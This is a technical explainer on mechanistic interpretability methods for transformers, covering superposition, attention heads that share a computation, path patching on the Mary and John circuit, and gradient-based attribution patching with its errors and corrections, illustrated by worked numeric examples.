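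Adler and Shavit's own construction has both properties. It computes m features with on the order of √m log m neurons, or about 20,000 neurons for a million features. When each input appears in relatively few of the ANDs, the construction gives each AND a random set of about log m neurons, which is about 20 in this example. The inputs "wet" and "cold", when active, each add 1 to all 20 neurons for "wet and cold". Each neuron subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it outputs 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The next step averages the 20 outputs.

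Spreading "wet and cold" over 20 neurons and averaging them makes interference tolerable. Each neuron also belongs to about 1,000 other ANDs, and some of their inputs may be active. A stray input can disturb a few of the 20 neurons but is unlikely to disturb most of them. Removing one neuron would reduce the signal for "wet and cold" by about 5% and slightly weaken about 1,000 other features.

It is less clear whether language models compute in this way. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that none of the results it surveys guarantees that training reaches such hand-built solutions. The problem is also simplified to yes-or-no features, and the construction's size grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. The bound weakens if the outputs may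 appear in any order. If errors are allowed, it falls to order m bits, or about 1,000 neurons for a million features, which is still 50 times the number needed to represent them.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) reaches a different answer in a different setting. It fixes the width of a layer and the number of active features, and calculates how many features the layer can hold before it stops computing ANDs reliably. When the layer is wide enough relative to the number of active features, this limit is the same, to first order, as the limit for recovering the inputs, so computing an AND directly requires no extra capacity. Adler and Shavit's bound instead arises because the network's parameters have to specify which of the many possible ANDs to compute.

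### One attention function, several heads

Attention heads can also divide a computation, since later layers receive only the sum of their outputs. Two heads with the same attention pattern, each writing half of a vector, are equivalent to one head that writes all of it.

The architecture sometimes forces components to split the work on a feature. One attention head works in only a small subspace of the residual stream, so copying a vector that extends beyond that subspace takes several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds that heads that attend to the previous token move non-overlapping parts of the stream.

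Another constraint is that standard attention weights cannot be negative. Two heads can get around this in a simpler form of attention that applies ReLU to the scores, replacing negative ones with zero. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that two such heads can exactly reproduce one head with unrestricted weights, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The first head handles the positive weights, and the second handles the negative ones and writes its output with the opposite sign.

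Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, found this kind of division in transformers trained on data from a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to one of the other two states, each with probability x, or stays where it is, and it emits a token that gives a clue about the state. To predict the next token, a model has to estimate the probabilities of the three states. These sum to 1, so the estimate varies in only two dimensions.

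Evidence from n steps ago should affect the current estimate in proportion to ζⁿ, where ζ = 1 − 3x. If x = 1/2, the process never stays in the same state, and ζ = −1/2. Evidence that it was in state 1 one step ago then counts against state 1 now, with a factor of −0.5. The same evidence from two steps ago counts in favour, with a factor of 0.25, and from three steps ago it counts against, with a factor of −0.125. One head cannot produce these alternating signs. When ζ was negative, transformers with one head formed an incomplete estimate and predicted worse. Transformers with two heads learned the predicted solution, in which one head handles even distances, the other handles odd distances, and the two write in opposite directions.

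The estimate is compact, but one rule for updating it requires two heads. The same heads could also handle a second process with ζ = +1/2, whose clues keep the same sign at every distance. Both heads would write the second process's clues with the same sign, into a separate subspace, while still writing the first process's clues with opposite signs.

The 2026 study *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests this kind of sharing. It builds on *Transformers learn factored representations*, in which Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Nothing in the tokens revealed the five parts. A joint code for the states of all five would use 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate codes would use 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the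 activations, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Models wide enough for the joint code gave similar results.

The follow-up study finds that processes represented in perpendicular subspaces need not have separate attention heads. The correct update for a process constrains only the total that all the heads write into its subspace, so the heads can divide that total in many ways. Some heads specialise in one process, some combine with others to update one process, and some contribute to several processes at once. The division depends on how quickly each process's clues lose influence, how many heads are available, and how training proceeds.

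An individual head's attention pattern can therefore look meaningless even when the heads together compute exactly the right thing. For example, suppose process A needs a weight of 0.6 on the previous token and 0.36 on the token before that, while process B needs 0.2 and 0.04. Head 1 attends to these tokens with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and head 2 with weights of 0.3 and 0.12. Neither pattern matches either process. But each head can also scale what it writes into each subspace. If head 1 multiplies A's information by 3 and head 2 multiplies it by −2, the totals for A are

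previous token: 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

token before that: 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.36

With factors of −1 and 2, the totals for B are 0.2 and 0.04, also exactly right. The study introduces a measure of this kind, called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what they write into a given subspace. Removing head 2 in the example would double A's weight on the previous token to 1.2 and change B's from 0.2 to −0.4, so both processes depend on both heads even though their encodings don't overlap.

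In a language model trained on ordinary text, researchers don't know the correct computation in advance, so the evidence for sharing is less direct. Some of the motivation for studying it came from toy models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers compressed five attention functions into two heads and found an overlapping arrangement much like that of features in superposition. The overlap tended to disappear when each function moved information between many dimensions instead of a few. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes heads that divide the earlier tokens between them and add their outputs to get the right answer.

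Jermyn and colleagues then looked for such sharing in their 18-layer model. They trained 100,000 features to replace an attention layer, and each feature could move information using any weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. At the same error, the second version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call the work preliminary and treat this result as moderate evidence that attention features are spread across heads. They also found signs that features are spread across layers. One dictionary trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed roughly half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error.

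## How does path patching show which components write and read a feature?

To count the components that write or read a feature, a researcher has to change one connection and keep the others fixed. But replacing a head's whole output changes the input to every later component, so the resulting change in the logit difference is the head's total effect along all routes to the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that this test cannot distinguish. In mediation, head A affects the answer only through head B. In amplification, head A affects the answer directly, and head B reads A's output and strengthens or cancels it. Patching either head changes the answer in both structures. Patching only the direct path from A to the output tells them apart, because it has no effect in mediation.

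### Patching one route

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the Mary and John task. The method needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender and a receiver. The sender is the head whose influence the researcher wants to measure. The receiver is the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The method takes four passes through the model:

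1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its output from the corrupted run and holding every other head at its output from the clean run. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally. Record the logit difference.

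The drop from the original logit difference measures how much the model depends on that route. Freezing the other heads in the third pass stops the sender's change from reaching the receiver through any of them. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs or the normalisation steps, so their "direct" route can run through an MLP. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which studies how Qwen3-1.7B refers back to one or several entities, uses a stricter version that restores all downstream components to their original values.

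Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, head B also feeds C, and all three write to the output. Corrupting A lowers the logit difference by 2.0. Path patching attributes 0.5 to the direct route from A to the output, 1.2 to the route into B, and 0.3 to the direct route into C. If the model responds linearly, these add up to 2.0, because every route from A starts with exactly one of those three steps. The 1.2 includes both the effect B passes directly to the output and any effect it passes through C.

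The result changes if nothing is frozen. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) corrupt one head in a clean run, let the rest of the model respond, and copy only the second head's changed output into another clean run. In the example, suppose 0.4 of B's 1.2 passes through C. Without freezing, C responds to the changes in both A and B, so the score for A and C rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The three parts now add up to 2.4 because the route from A through B to C is counted twice.

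Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their scores as evidence that one head depends on another, directly or indirectly. They also point out that the receiver's influence on the answer limits the score, so pairs whose receiver strongly affects the answer tend to score higher.

### Testing a whole set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Its output is

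f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each of the four copies of x corresponds to one route. Setting x₃ to the corrupted input and the other three copies to the clean input corrupts only the route through both layers.

A hypothesis names the routes that matter. The researcher supplies the clean input to those routes and the corrupted input to all the others, then measures how far the output moves. If the hypothesis is right, it should barely move. The score is

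proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the named routes clean) / (average change with no route clean)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads each. In that account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. Induction heads in the second layer use these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The model had one such first-layer head and two induction heads. Keeping only the routes in this account explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss.

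The researchers then added routes through other first-layer heads, including some that carry information from several recent tokens. They also found that one induction head repeated certain words that had already appeared. With routes for this behaviour included, the hypothesis explained 73.5%. The three-head explanation was correct but left out most of what the induction heads did.

### When the parts do not sum

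Now suppose B no longer feeds C, and a later component adds the three routes' contributions of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3 but caps the sum at 1.5. On the clean prompt, the sum is 2.0, so the output is 1.5. Corrupting all three routes reduces the output to 0, so the total effect is 1.5.

| Route from head A | Loss from corrupting it alone | Gain from restoring it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to the output | 0 | 0.5 |
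| Through head B | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Through head C | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the three | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| All three at once | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If we corrupt the routes one at a time, only B appears to matter, and the individual effects add up to less than half the total effect. The effects of restoring them one at a time add up to more than the total.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the missing term. For any one component,

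total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

The pure indirect effect is the gain from restoring the component alone in a corrupted run. The pure direct effect is the gain from restoring everything except that component. The interaction is the total effect minus these two effects. For head B in the example, the three values are 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. Corrupting a component in a clean run measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, which for B is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, as in the table.

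The interaction can be nearly as large as the pure indirect effect. On the Mary and John task, one head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has a pure indirect effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, and an interaction of −2.28. Corrupting this head in a clean run therefore lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth.

Some studies calculate the indirect effect of restoring a component by subtracting its direct effect from its total effect, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. In the capped example, this gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 for the routes through B and C, although restoring those two alone gives 1.5. The results differ because subtraction counts the whole interaction as part of the indirect effect.

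Direct effects on the logits are more nearly additive, because little more than the final normalisation comes after them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) patched the direct paths from ten neurons to the logits together and got the same result as adding the ten separate effects.

### The first circuit found this way

Wang and colleagues found their 2022 circuit by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the 26 heads fall into seven groups:

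| Group | Heads | Role | Receiver in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits | Logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name appeared before, and where | Values (2 heads) and keys (1 head) of the S-inhibition heads |
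| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal by attending to "went", the word after the first "John" | Values (2 heads) and keys (2 heads) of the S-inhibition heads |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to "went", for the induction heads | Keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing | Logits, after removing the name movers |

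Path patching showed which heads were connected, and Wang and colleagues used other tests to find what each group did. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the output most favoured more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the routes from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

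To measure faithfulness, they replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs on sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They gave its size as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token position. If each head is counted only once, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

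Neither figure includes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left intact throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore move most of the information about the names, but the MLPs also contribute an amount that neither figure counts.

### Finding the writers of a direction

The same approach works for a feature with direction φ (of length 1) and value z = φ·h. Let oᵢ be what component i adds to the stream at the chosen token. Between prompts A and B, its contribution to the feature changes by

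Δᵢ = φ·oᵢ(A) − φ·oᵢ(B)

The residual stream is the sum of its writers' outputs, so the changes Δᵢ add up exactly to the change in z, as long as the embedding counts as a writer. Each writer's share is Δᵢ divided by the total. To test whether that share affects the answer, the researcher runs prompt B and adds Δᵢφ to component i's output. This changes only the part of the output along φ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow for this kind of patch by splitting an activation into its projection onto a subspace and a remainder, which can be patched separately.

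Makelov and colleagues measured these contributions for their name-position direction in GPT-2 small. They compared every head and MLP at the last token, and only the S-inhibition heads' contributions changed with the order of the names. Production of the feature therefore seems localised, with at most four heads writing it. Wu and colleagues' head-by-head search in layer 8 suggested that it is spread more widely, but they trained new directions and counted flipped answers instead of measuring contributions along one fixed direction.

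The last components to write a feature are often not the ones that computed it. The S-inhibition heads copy the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched those earlier heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When only the repeated name was different, it fell by less than 8% as much. Counting the four S-inhibition heads as the writers therefore covers only the last step, and finding the earlier components requires repeating the search with those four heads as receivers.

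Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, search for writers without using a corrupted prompt. A head computes its attention score for two tokens by comparing their residual stream vectors, and in GPT-2 small this comparison splits into 64 pairs of directions. Usually 20 or fewer of these pairs account for the score, and often only two or three. Franco and Crovella then measure how much each earlier head wrote along those directions. This takes only one forward pass, but it explains only the attention score. Testing the effect on the model's answer still requires an intervention.

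### Finding the readers

To test one reader, the researcher changes the feature only in that component's input. For an attention head's query, the steps are:

1. Run prompts A and B and save the residual stream entering the head.
2. Compute the head's query from h_B + (φ·h_A − φ·h_B)φ, which is prompt B's stream with prompt A's value of the feature.
3. Run prompt B again with this query, leaving the head's keys and values and the inputs of all other components unpatched.
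4. Let the later layers respond and record the change in the logit difference.

The researcher then repeats this for the head's keys, its values and every other possible reader. Keys and values come from the positions that the head attends to, so the researcher has to patch them at those positions.

Testing the three inputs separately shows whether the feature affects where a head attends (through its query or key) or what it copies (through its value). The name movers read the position signal through their queries. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) finds a group of heads in vision-language models that use their values to pass along a pointer to one of several panels. Patching these heads' values from another prompt moved the pointer 87.5% of the time. Patching their queries left the answer unchanged 86.9% of the time, and patching their keys did so 99.2% of the time.

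A related test intervenes on attention patterns. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) patches an early layer while holding the attention patterns of chosen later heads at their original values. Any part of the effect that disappears must have depended on where those heads attend. The reverse test imposes the changed patterns without the early patch. In this study, the patterns of a few "decision heads" accounted for a substantial part of the effect.

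### Counting each side

A researcher can rank the writers by their share of the change in z and the readers by their effect on the answer, then count how many of each are needed to account for, say, 90% of the total. A low writer count supports localised production, and a low reader count supports localised reading. The reader count is less reliable because readers' effects may interact, so the researcher should also patch the top readers together.

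Researchers can also undercount the components involved if they keep a few routes clean and check only that the answer survives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components whose majority vote determines the output. With five components, any three are enough to fix the result, so a hypothesis that names three scores as well as one that names all five. The researcher would have to corrupt different sets of components to find the other two.

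Nguyen and colleagues gave models logic puzzles and studied the points at which a model chooses its next premise or rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the 30 most important heads at these points, about 3% of all heads, restored nearly all of the difference between the corrupted and clean runs. Patching the top 30 heads that collect facts and rules from the prompt mostly restored much less, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to several heads carrying overlapping information. These experiments patched whole heads, so they do not show how many components write or read any particular direction.

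### Applications to newer models

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) applied path patching to Gemma and Llama models. In their task, box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. The corrupted prompts shuffle which object is in which box.

Oh and Demberg worked backwards in five stages, patching either queries or values at each stage. They found that one group of heads retrieves the object and an earlier group determines where those heads attend. When they replaced the earlier group's attention patterns in Gemma 2 9B with those from a prompt that called for the other box, the logit for "rabbit" rose by 6.8, while the logit for that prompt's own answer rose by only 0.3. The earlier heads therefore select a location but do not supply the object. The results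 suggest that the model leaves the original description unchanged and applies the swap when it needs to answer.

After pruning, the circuit in Gemma 2 9B had 38 of 672 heads. It chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. But the average margin in favour of the right object fell from 8.9 to 2.8, so the circuit is much less faithful by that measure than by accuracy. The circuit's size also depends on choices Oh and Demberg made in advance. They kept the top 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads in the five stages, then removed those that contributed less than 1%.

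Path patching also needs a receiver to start from, so researchers tend to use it where the computation already looks localised. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 stood out. They tested every head as a sender into those two and found one main writer, in layer 20.

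They did not run path patching on Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B because they judged that no small set of heads stood out in either model. This is convincing for Gemma, whose top two heads scored 0.08 and 0.07, but less convincing for Llama, whose top two scored 0.23 and 0.09. Llama's gap is wider than the one in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13 and they did use path patching. Their other reason was that the residual stream entering the top heads' layers in Llama and Gemma already separated the two answers. That suggests the signal originates earlier, but it does not show how many heads produce it.

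### Cost and the choice of prompts

All senders can share the two recording passes, but each sender needs two more. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers therefore takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 passes for each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, so one step of their search took at least 58,000 passes. Measuring every edge separately requires at least one final pass per edge for each pair, or about 8.8 million passes for the 43,993 edges of Qwen3-4B and 200 pairs. Path patching a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model took Oh and Demberg about 16 hours on one H100 data-centre graphics processor. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), gradient methods replace most of these runs with an estimate from two forward passes and one backward pass.

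Like activation patching, path patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a range such as "40-", where the next token is a number 88% of the time. When they added noise to the first number in the input to one head in layer 5, this fell to 82.5%. When they instead patched in the head's output for a different number, it stayed at 88%. The head probably helps to recognise that the token is a number, and the second test would miss this because the token is a number in both prompts.

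In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues' corrupted prompts used three different names, so no name was repeated and patching revealed the heads that detect repetition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that if the corrupted prompt instead swaps the two names, which keeps the repetition, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 when heads are patched one at a time. One of them had ranked second under the three-name prompts.

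But the three-name prompts also produce more interaction. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by corrupting them and by restoring them gives nearly the same order with swapped names (correlation 0.92). With three new names the correlation is 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it is 0.15.

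## How do attribution methods estimate the effect of every edge?

Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small exactly, over 200 pairs of prompts, would take at least about 6.5 million forward passes. Attribution methods replace nearly all of these passes with an estimate from gradients.

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this gradient for every activation in one backward pass. If the model responded linearly, multiplying the gradient by a change in the activation would give the exact effect on the logit difference. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, uses this product as an estimate.

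### One gradient for each reader

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. Suppose writer u outputs zᵤ on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ on the corrupted one, and m is the logit difference. Corrupting the edge from u to reader v changes v's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ, so to first order

m(edge corrupted) ≈ m(clean) + (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

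where ∇ᵥm is the gradient of m with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The estimated drop in the logit difference is therefore

score(u → v) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

For example, if the writer's output differs by (2, −1) between the prompts and the gradient at the reader's input is (0.5, 0.3), the score is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. A positive score means the edge helps move the model's output toward the right answer.

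One backward pass is enough for all the edges because a reader's input is the sum of what its edges carry. Adding a small vector to any edge into a reader changes that sum in the same way, so all the edges into that reader have the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 writers and, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head, 445 reader inputs. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the difference in each writer's output, and a backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradient at each reader input. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of its writer's difference and its reader input's gradient.

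The same calculation can estimate how strongly each component reads a single feature. If the feature has direction φ and its value differs by Δz between the prompts, the score for reader v is Δz (φ · ∇ᵥm). A researcher can use these scores to shortlist readers before patching them one at a time.

### When the gradient is flat

The estimate can fail when the output depends nonlinearly on the edge's value. Suppose an edge carries a number x, the output is min(x, 1), and x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the output is constant near x = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and the edge's score is also 0, an error called saturation.

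Some metrics have this problem for every edge at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Syed and colleagues point out that it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched. All its gradients are zero there, so every edge scores 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids relying on the gradient at a single point by using integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct effect, 1.

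In practice, the method samples the path at K evenly spaced points, including the clean end but not the corrupted end. With K = 5, the samples are at x = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is 0.6.

| Where the method samples the gradient | Score (true effect: 1) |
|---|---|
| Clean point only | 0 |
| Corrupted point only | 3 |
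| Both ends | 1.5 |
| 2 steps | 0 |
| 5 steps | 0.6 |
| 10 steps | 0.9 |
| 100 steps | 0.99 |

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks in GPT-2 small and measured how faithful the resulting circuits were. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits on one task, but every larger number did about equally well, and they settled on five. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the true average. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding a faithful circuit may not require accurate scores. In their main comparison, sampling only the two ends of the path did about as well as five steps on five of the six tasks.

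Adding steps cannot remove all the error, because the method averages along a different path from the one exact patching takes. It blends the two prompts' input embeddings, which changes every activation in the model at once, while exact patching changes one edge and leaves the rest of the model's input clean. Samuel Marks and colleagues blend internal activations instead, but they have to work through the model layer by layer, so the amount of computation grows with the model's depth.

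### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the response of the layers after the patched component. They add the next term of the approximation. If a component's activation changes by δ, then

change in m ≈ ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the gradient itself changes. For example, if the output is x² and x falls from 1 to 0, the first term predicts a change of −2. The second term adds 1, which gives the exact change of −1.

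This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The full correction takes extra backward passes for each component, so Zhang and Wang apply it mainly to components whose second term is large relative to the first.

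How much a correction helps depends on the task. On the Mary and John task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was 18% of the range of true effects in GPT-2 small and 20% in Llama 3.1 8B. A correction in five sub-steps reduced it to 3% and 4%. On factual recall, the error was 53% in Llama and 61% in Gemma 2 9B, and the same correction reduced it only to 49% and 57%. A single-step correction wouldn't help with min(x, 1) either, because at x = 3 both the gradient and the curvature are zero.

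Some of the errors can also be measured directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Exact patching on a few prompts can therefore correct the estimates on others. On factual completion, this cut the error in the estimates of attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%.

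### Freezing the nonlinearities

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), short for relevance patching, keeps the attribution formula but changes the backward pass by treating part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input x by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The ordinary gradient accounts for how the gate changes with x, while RelP holds the gate at its value on the clean prompt. It treats the scale factor in normalisation the same way.

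For min(x, 1) at x = 3, RelP treats the output as x times 1/3 and holds the 1/3 constant. If the corrupted value is 0, the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the true effect and takes only one backward pass to compute. If the corrupted value is 2, both inputs give an output of 1, so the true effect is 0, but the score is (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3. RelP works well here only when the output shrinks roughly in proportion to the input.

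Many newer models also multiply two signals inside each MLP. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves each credit, so the total is 6.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients for choosing neurons and found RelP better in almost all settings. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

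Their version also freezes the attention patterns, which leaves out every effect on where a head attends. A head's queries and keys affect its output only through its pattern, so with the pattern fixed, every edge into a query or key scores exactly 0. In the Mary and John circuit, this would hide the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries and the previous-token heads' effect on the induction heads' keys. A feature that affects later heads only by changing where they attend would appear to be unused.

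### How close the estimates are

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked both methods against exact patching on 100 pairs of Mary and John prompts. They did not freeze attention patterns in these experiments, so the results do not validate the version that does. The table gives the correlation between estimated and exact effects:

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
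|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

RelP's advantage is largest for MLPs in the GPT-2 models, partly because the first MLP acts almost as a second embedding. Changing its output changes the residual stream a lot, and a linear estimate is least reliable for large changes. Both methods did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, than in Gemma 2 2B.

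These correlations are for whole components. For edges, Syed and colleagues studied a small model that completes Python docstrings and found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. They estimated that the scores were typically about twice the size of the exact effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, the scores were better than an automated search using exact patching at recovering the edges of circuits that researchers had found by hand.

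The integrated version's advantage over the plain version is among the top 50 or so edges. On all six of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, its scores correlated with exact effects at above 0.8, and more closely than the plain version's. But its average error was about the same, and its ranking of the full set of edges was further from the exact ranking. Missing a top edge can matter a great deal, because a single edge can be essential. When GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject, the plain method missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and the circuits it found were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

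On the Mary and John task, circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.

### Positive and negative scores

To find a circuit for a task, researchers average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts. If an edge raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average is 0, so it drops out of the ranking even though it affects the output on every prompt. Averaging absolute values would keep the edge, but estimation errors would no longer cancel. An edge with no effect and random errors of ±0.5 would average 0.5.

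An edge's score varies a lot between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For attribution scores, it often exceeded the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, an edge's score would have the opposite sign from its mean on about 2% of prompts when the standard deviation is half the mean, and on about 16% when the two are equal.

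Researchers also have to choose whether to rank the averages by signed or absolute value. Suppose four edges contribute +5, −4, +3 and −1 to a logit difference of 3. The top two by signed value are +5 and +3, which give a logit difference of 8, far above the model's 3. The top two by absolute value are +5 and −4, which give only 1. Absolute ranking finds edges that lower the logit difference as well as those that raise it. An account of the whole behaviour has to include both kinds, such as the edges from the negative name movers that lower it, so Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores.

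### Choosing edges more carefully

A 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used Mueller and colleagues' benchmark to test ways to improve this process. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One successful approach averaged the scores from several attribution methods and a slower method that learns which edges to remove.

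Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the integrated-gradient scores but changed how they selected edges. When they calculated the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. They then bootstrapped the scores by repeatedly sampling the training data with replacement, and kept an edge only if the confidence interval for its score was clearly on one side of zero.

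On validation data, this filter improved scores for all six combinations of model and task on a measure that rewards circuits for doing the task well, but it worsened four of the six on a measure of how closely circuits match the full model. The alternative used for the second measure reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, which prevents a small circuit from filling up with harmful edges.

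They also replaced the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming. Greedy selection starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit, while integer linear programming searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. On test data, their final combination for each measure beat greedy selection in four of six cases. The largest gain on the first measure was about 11%.

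Nikankin and colleagues found that selecting edges with integer programming raised the total score far more than it raised faithfulness. Since the selection was nearly optimal for the given scores, they concluded that the scores themselves differ from the edges' true importance.

### What a total score can support

Even if the scores were accurate, adding up the scores in a circuit would not measure how much of the effect the circuit preserves on its own. In the earlier example, three routes contributed 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3 to a sum capped at 1.5. Integrated gradients assigns them 0.375, 0.9 and 0.225, which add up to the total effect of 1.5. The largest route gets 60% of the attribution, but keeping only that route preserves 1.2 of the 1.5, or 80%.

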